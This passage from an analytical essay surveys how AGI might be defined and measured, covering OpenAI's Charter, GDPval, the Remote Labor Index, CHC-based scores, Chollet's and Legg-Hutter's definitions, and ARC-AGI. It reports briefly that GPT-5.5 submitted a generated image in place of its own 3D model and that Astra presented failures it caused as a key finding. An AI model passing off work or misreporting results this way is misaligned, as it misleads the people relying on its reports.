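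A company can also lose money while its models improve. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was loss-making when the clause became public and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The reported wording partly allows for this by requiring only the *ability* to generate profits. But somebody then has to forecast the profits, so the figure no longer has the certainty that made it attractive.

### How GDPval tests professional work

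Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) avoid these problems in *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, by testing the work directly. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if computer work made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

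Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international standards that the manager has to look up. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, each of which takes a professional about seven hours on average. To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and two graders agree only 71% of the time.

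In the original tests, graders judged 47.6% of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the professional's. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's review for the research institute Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations, but each occupation contributes the same number of tasks to the score, however much its workers earn in total. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% therefore does not show that it could do 74% of the work in these occupations, or "most" of it.

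The score also leaves out the time needed to supervise the model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for GPT-5, which beat the professional in 39% of comparisons. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average task and GPT-5 needed about 5, but reviewing the model's work takes 109 minutes, and the professional still has to do the task in the other 61% of cases. The expected time is therefore 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 reduces the time per task by only 11%, even though it works about 90 times as fast as a professional. This estimate somewhat understates the savings, since some work that loses the comparison would still be usable, but it also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

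### How the Remote Labor Index tests freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got most of their tasks by buying projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed, including the brief, the input files and the finished product. The benchmark has 240 projects, among them 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and computer games. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

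At the launch in October 2025, the best system, the agent Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results, which are 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this figure covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

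Some of the rise since launch comes from a better harness. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, compared with one hour in the first tests, and a separate critic agent sent unsatisfactory work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50. Using a better setup is arguably fair, since a customer would also use the best one available, but it means the scores don't directly measure how much the models improved.

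The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. After calibration on older models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. On one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator rather than its own crude 3D model. An evaluator would notice this only by opening the 3D file, and current AI judges often can't operate the software well enough to do that.

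### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 2.5% at a medium setting on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The difference in settings can hardly explain such a gap, so two careful tests of paid work support opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.2 could do most economically valuable work.

Brand and Burnham point to several differences between the tests. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, which the model delivers as text or office documents. The projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly call for images, video, audio or 3D models, partly because evaluators must be able to judge the results in a web viewer. Models are generally weaker at this kind of work, and the test computers lacked some professional software, such as Photoshop. Brand and Burnham also mention that the freelance projects in the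 index take people longer. The type of work probably matters more than length, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones.

Neither test draws a random sample from the economy, and both leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. Their rankings of models partly match: Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 on both the Remote Labor Index and an outside firm's version of GDPval. This is useful convergent evidence for choosing between two models. But the Charter sets a threshold, so the tests also need to give similar estimates of each model's level of capability.

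The level changes even within one test if the scorer counts money instead of projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch, and these were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money.

### What OpenAI reported for Astra

GDPval is OpenAI's closest test of the definition of AGI in its Charter, and it would have been the obvious score to publish alongside "Welcome to the AGI era". The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval result. It lists 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, both higher than any other model's score in the same tables.

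AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. OpenAI lists a score of 18.1% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a post from Zapier's Wade Foster, republished by eChai Ventures, gives 28.8%. The two may have used different settings. With either score, Astra did much better than its predecessor but still failed more than half of the test.

Agents' Last Exam has a better claim to breadth. A Berkeley team led by Dawn Song built its 1,490 tasks with more than 250 industry experts, using the US government's classification of occupations, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*. Astra passed 59.3% of the tasks, a large advance on the 26.2% passed by the best system in the team's first results. That is "most" of the tasks experts chose for the exam, but a system could pass that many without being able to hold any of the jobs they came from.

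### Whole jobs and physical work

Employees have to find out what a task is, gather the background and notice when something has gone wrong. Most benchmarks do part of this for the model. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding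 about the models it was studying. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. These results show that a model can meet most of the requirements of a job and still not be able to do it. They don't show that AI would fail everywhere, because Epoch is one small research organisation and its work is harder to specify than a lot of office work.

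GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both omit physical work, although the Charter's wording does not exclude it. This is construct under-representation on a large scale, and we could not infer from perfect scores on both tests whether a system could pass Nilsson's test. However, robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. Between August and November 2026, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%, and general language models now rank first and second. Most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

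A company could reasonably restrict its definition to work done on a computer, but it would have to say so, because "most digital work" is a much weaker claim than "most work".

### "Most" needs weights

Even a perfect test of every task in the economy would not settle how to combine the results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing domains by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. That selection makes sense for tracking frontier models, but it doesn't test the Charter's definition, which concerns most economically valuable work.

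AI changes wages, which seem the natural weights for tasks because they reflect what people will pay for the work. Suppose an economy spends 100 units a year on work, and an AI system can do tasks worth 60 of them. If the pass mark is one half, the system qualifies as AGI. Because the AI is cheap, the price of those tasks then falls by 90%. If people buy the same quantity as before, those tasks now cost 6 units, while the rest still cost 40. The AI's tasks are now 6 out of 46 units, or 13% of the total, so the same system no longer qualifies.

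| | Tasks the AI can do | Other tasks | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After a 90% fall, same quantities | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| After a 90% fall, ten times the quantity of AI work | 60 | 40 | 60% |

People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If they bought about seven times as much of the AI's work, the system would pass again, and if they bought ten times as much, its share would return to 60%. So with current prices as weights, whether a system is AGI depends partly on how much more of its work customers want, and a system could fail the test because it made most work nearly free.

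The best reply is to fix the weights in advance. A definition could refer to the work that Americans did in 2018, at 2018 wages, so that a later fall in prices would make no difference. Statisticians do something similar when they track inflation with a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues' Remote Labor Index already has a measure of this kind, called "autoflation", which is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of a fixed bundle of projects. Projects that the AI fails are counted at the freelancer's price. If three projects cost $200 each from freelancers, and an AI can do only one of them acceptably, for $20, the cost of the bundle falls from $600 to $420, so autoflation is 30%.

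A fixed basket of tasks solves the arithmetic problem, and I see no way to make "most" precise without one, or at least without a rule for updating it. But the tasks go out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. Updating the basket brings back the original problem in another form. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and if a test drops tasks as AI masters them, AI will always seem far from mastering the whole set.

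A basket from 2018 also contains none of the jobs that people have taken up since. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do their next jobs. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without being fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appear. They may well be right, but a fixed basket cannot test this because it contains no new jobs.

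## Definitions based on human cognitive abilities

A tester might judge whether an AI system could learn future jobs by testing the abilities people use to learn them, such as reasoning, memory and perception. There is a good argument for starting from people, because they are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test each one. A definition based on this research does not change with wages, and a narrow product cannot meet it just by making a lot of money.

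Another advantage is that psychologists drew up the list of abilities before the argument about AGI began. As Aguilera Briones notes, a developer can't quietly drop an ability from the list after seeing its model do badly. But somebody still has to adapt the tests to machines and decide how much weight to give each one.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The most widely used theory of how human cognitive abilities are organized is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many tests by a smaller number of underlying dimensions. Suppose thousands of people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and shape puzzles. All four scores correlate, but vocabulary correlates most strongly with general knowledge, and number series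 with shape puzzles. A factor analyst could explain this pattern by one ability that affects vocabulary and general knowledge, another that affects number series and shape puzzles, and a more general ability that affects all four.

CHC theory has three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list of digits. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge, which is roughly what a person has learned from their culture. The top level is the general factor, or g, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among different tests. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's, listed 16 broad abilities in 2009, including smell and touch.

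Factor analysis of human scores shows how people differ from one another, but it does not establish whether abilities group the same way in AI models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that comparing families of models requires separate evidence that the test items keep the same meaning across those families.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper's 33 authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

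| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
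| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scoring rules differ from domain to domain. For science, a model gets the full 2 points if it can earn the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of high school, in two of the three subjects of physics, chemistry and biology. For inductive reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues use private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. A model gets no points if it scores below the median person, 1 point if it scores between the 50th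 and 90th percentiles, and 2 points if it scores at the 90th or above. They award these points separately for puzzles shown as images and for the same kind of puzzle described in words.

Because of such cut-offs, a score of 57 does not mean that GPT-5 had 57% of an adult's intelligence. A model can earn four of the points only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 did so on more than 30% of them. If OpenAI had reduced that to 6%, the model would still have received none of those four points.

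Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for people to grade by hand and treat most of the existing benchmarks they mention as necessary but not sufficient for passing. They argue that this approach will stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions because graders can switch to better tests as these appear. They acknowledge that different graders can therefore give the same model different scores. That is tolerable in research, but the parties to a contract that depended on a score of 100 would also have to agree on the grader.

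GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but newer scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published figures in November. The writer Benjamin Todd doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100%, but he was guessing (Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*). GPT-6 Astra may do better than GPT-5 on adaptation, where GPT-5 scored zero, because Hendrycks and colleagues compare their test of it to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman called "saturated", but adaptation is worth only 1 point out of 100.

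In October 2025, Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps, but that long-term memory storage would require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. In a later note on their essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

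### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Researchers at Google DeepMind have also compared AI with people, but without combining the results into a single score. Their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* classified systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was narrow and strong, while OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was perhaps general and weak. As Todd explains, a system reaches "competent AGI" when it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" when it matches the 90th. The paper's 2025 update placed the models of the time one level below competent, at "emerging AGI".

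The grid does not specify which tasks make up the wide range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which shares several authors with *Levels of AGI*, lists ten abilities to test. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties that require a system to combine the basic ones.

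Burnell and colleagues would test each of the ten faculties with many tasks of different formats and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that models cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. If a system outscored 70% of them on memory, it would be at the 70th percentile for memory, and its ten percentiles would form its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten percentiles into a single score or set a pass mark for AGI.

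This design is more careful than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it was still only a design when Burnell and colleagues published it in March 2026. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they were working with academics to build new tests.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

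Adding up scores lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. A system that scores 90% in all ten domains has the same mean as one that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. If the tenth domain is long-term memory storage, the second system forgets every conversation as soon as it ends.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary mean with a family of means that penalise such gaps. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, then

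AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more.

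| Domain scores | Ordinary mean (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (He used the 58% that Hendrycks and colleagues first gave for GPT-5.) He also replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, so he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true figure is 0. This hardly affects the final score, which would be about 22 instead of 24 with a real zero.

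However, the final score depends heavily on whether the weakest domain is near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. The ordinary mean rises only from 58 to 61, but his measure rises from 24 to about 55. Such a large increase may be right if memory is what holds the system back. But dividing the domains more finely produces more zeros. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean to the subtests within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that domain fell from 70% to 19%, largely because it scored zero on adaptation.

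Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles solved and an average of domain scores are in different units, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Convergent evidence would require showing, across many models, that the new measure correlates with other measures of general capability more strongly than the ordinary mean does.

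Hendrycks and colleagues accept the basic objection. They write that a system that scored 90% with no long-term memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total. They could also point out, though they don't, that they require 100% for AGI and that every mean in Fourati's family equals 100% only when all ten domains do. Fourati's measure therefore changes how far away AGI appears to be, but not which systems qualify. Compensation becomes a problem when people use a lower threshold. A model could reach the 95% in Khoja's forecast while missing half of the points for memory storage.

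### Equal weights

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting every domain equally. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets 9 points from the two together, as does a system with those scores reversed. Reynolds thinks the first system lacks something essential to general intelligence, while the second is merely slow.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they use equal weights to avoid taking a position on which abilities matter most, and that other weights could be reasonable. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give it more weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that the same is true of AI. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, would object more fundamentally that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence when a system has practiced it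 a lot.

I think equal weights are less agnostic than they look, because the weight each ability gets depends on how the list divides up the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues have three domains for memory, worth 30 points, while memory is only one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues also have no separate domain for attention, metacognition or social cognition. They count cognitive empathy as common sense, for instance, and the recognition of facial emotions as visual processing. The same model could therefore have quite different averages on the two lists, even though both teams drew on research into human cognition.

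The effective weights also differ from the stated ones because the domains overlap. Visual processing is officially worth 10 points, but 4 working memory points and 2 reasoning points also depend on images or video. A model with poor vision could therefore lose 16 points or more. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points better on Raven's matrices when the puzzles are described in words instead of shown as images. They conclude that the remaining weakness is mainly in perception. If so, part of the variance in the reasoning score is construct-irrelevant, because a model that reasons well can lose points for poor vision.

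### Which people to compare with

Hendrycks and colleagues' tests apply several different standards for "a well-educated adult". A model earns the points for fluency (producing ideas or words quickly) by matching a typical well-educated adult. Full marks on Raven's matrices require a score at the 90th percentile of the population, and the top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to the 80th percentile of test-takers or better. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, rather than anyone with a college degree. Very few people can solve competition geometry, judge pitch and rhythm, and reach the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices. An AI could therefore outperform most well-educated adults in every domain and still not count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to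 English and, in places, centred on the United States.

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for lacking robust comparisons with people. They would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. This group is much easier to outperform than the skilled adults of *Levels of AGI*. Most people can't write a working computer program, so even a mediocre AI programmer would outscore most of a representative sample. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because employers don't hire people at random. The representative sample is better suited to describing ordinary human cognition, but skilled adults are a better comparison for deciding whether AI can replace professionals.

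Comparing a system with people on ten faculties at once also raises a statistical problem. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it does not follow for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, a system just above the median on every faculty would outscore only about one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) on all ten, and almost everyone else would beat it on at least one. Abilities in people are positively correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still less than half.

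A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would avoid most of this problem, because at most about 10% of people could beat it on at least one of them. Burnell and colleagues say such a system could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

### Bodies and independent action

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. But they give 10 points to speed, which also depends on equipment. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a cognitive faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they think testers should measure it for every task. They do include control of a body or robot, as part of generation.

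Other researchers who start from CHC theory give the body much more importance. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) includes a sensory and motor domain, on the grounds that the body is central to human cognition. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses a very similar scheme and divides the domains into two equally weighted groups, so a system with no sensory or motor ability could get at most half marks for generality, however well it reasoned. CHC theory does not settle which choice is right, since McGrew's list of broad abilities includes both physical and mental ones.

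Hendrycks and colleagues also give little weight to acting independently. Planning is worth 1 point, and a typical test is to arrange a trip to three European cities around flights and a meeting. The system only has to produce the plan, not book anything or cope with a cancelled flight. Todd thought in early 2026 that AI was still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Someone who thinks of AGI as an AI that can be left to do such things would call the low weight on acting independently construct under-representation.

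Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are defining human-level cognition and that their score does not directly predict automation. They use separate terms for AI that can survive and acquire resources by itself and AI that can do all of AI research without people. They also note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that a cognitive profile cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

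### Whether notes and tools count as memory

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage partly because of the test's rules. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools and start a new session before testing the model's recall. They do this to exclude "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can work with at one time, so the model doesn't need to store it in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also consider looking up facts with a search engine a workaround, but allow it for questions about current affairs.

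Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. Results for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product people use. They admit that testing the whole system has an odd consequence, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Their partial solution is to give the people in the comparison the same tools. The choice of tools can matter as much as the choice of people. One reader replied to Todd that a human expert is far more capable at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with mathematical software.

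Burnell and colleagues' approach to long-term memory seems better to me, because they would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. If notes and long context windows break down after a few weeks, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, a test that lasts a few weeks will show this without a ban on tools. And if a system with a file of notes remembers its users' names, preferences and projects as well as a human assistant would, I see little reason to give it a zero. Under Fourati's measure, if a notes file had earned GPT-5 only 3 of the 10 points for memory storage, its overall score would have more than doubled.

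## Definitions based on learning new skills efficiently

Tests of human abilities measure what a system can do, but not how much training it needed to do it. A person who does well on Raven's matrices may have seen a dozen such puzzles before, while a model may have trained on a million. Some researchers think this difference matters more than the score, and define intelligence by how well a system handles situations it has not prepared for.

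### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviewed dozens of earlier definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. At each step it receives an observation and a reward from its environment, then chooses an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. If it is right, it keeps the coins as its reward. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

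The formal version adds up the agent's performance over every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which is 1/1,024 if the shortest program is 10 bits long and about one in a million if it is 20 bits long.

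Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. For example, a person who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 would expect 10 next, although a complicated polynomial also fits the series and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

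Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computing brings an estimate closer to the true value. They concede that this limitation makes a practical test hard to build.

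The score also depends on the reference machine, which sets the programming language used to measure complexity. Somebody could design a language in which the one-bit program "1" starts a game of chess and every other program begins with "0". Chess would then have a weight of one half, and a program that could do nothing else might get half of the highest possible score. Switching between two languages changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other. This limits the effect of the choice, but the weights are exponential, so a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

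### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures intelligence over a stated scope of tasks instead of on one absolute scale for all minds, because people are good at only a narrow range of the tasks a computer could simulate. For example, people can find a nearly optimal short route through a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb. For human-like AI, Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people.

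Chollet's main argument is that a machine's skill at a task is not evidence of intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many new skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess computer may have no such ability. Its developers can give it any level of skill by writing knowledge of the game into the program (priors) or by letting it practise without limit (experience). By Chollet's definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

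Learning also has to go beyond the examples. Suppose a system sees that the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the short rule fails, while a longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet measures how far a task demands this kind of adjustment by its generalisation difficulty:

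GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

H is another symbol for Kolmogorov complexity. S is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and T is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. H(S | T) is the number of bits needed to produce S for someone who already has T. If S is 1,000 bits long and H(S | T) is 300 bits, the difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3. If T already works in the test, the difficulty is zero. In outline, Chollet divides this difficulty by the system's priors plus its experience, then averages the result over all tasks in the scope, giving more weight to tasks that people value more.

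A system would score low on Chollet's measure if its developers had relied on large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge to give it every skill in a fixed set of today's jobs. Critics can reply that people often want the skill itself. For example, a patient would choose an experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn over a brilliant student. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he agrees that skill is the right measure when a particular task is the end goal.

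Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, and developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on. He therefore designed a test intended to make priors and experience equal for all test-takers, so that they would not have to be measured. The tasks rely only on knowledge that he believes people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. Each task is also new, so in theory nobody has practised it.

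### How AI systems overtook ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This takes people about 30 seconds. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model keeps training during the test. Ordinary language models did badly until companies trained them to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

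ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry that year scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Another top-ranked entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open-source language model on four graphics processors. Its developer attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices (Frieder, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, 2026).

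The foundation regards some of the progress on these puzzles as real, since it coincided with the arrival of models that could reason well enough to write software. But it also believes that part of the progress came from leading developers training their models on similar puzzles, intentionally or not. A model can invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation has some direct evidence of such training. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta". Those are the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, so the model was already familiar with this type of puzzle, even if every puzzle it was tested on was new.

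### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The rules and the aim are not explained, so the player has to work out both by exploring, then plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as arrows.

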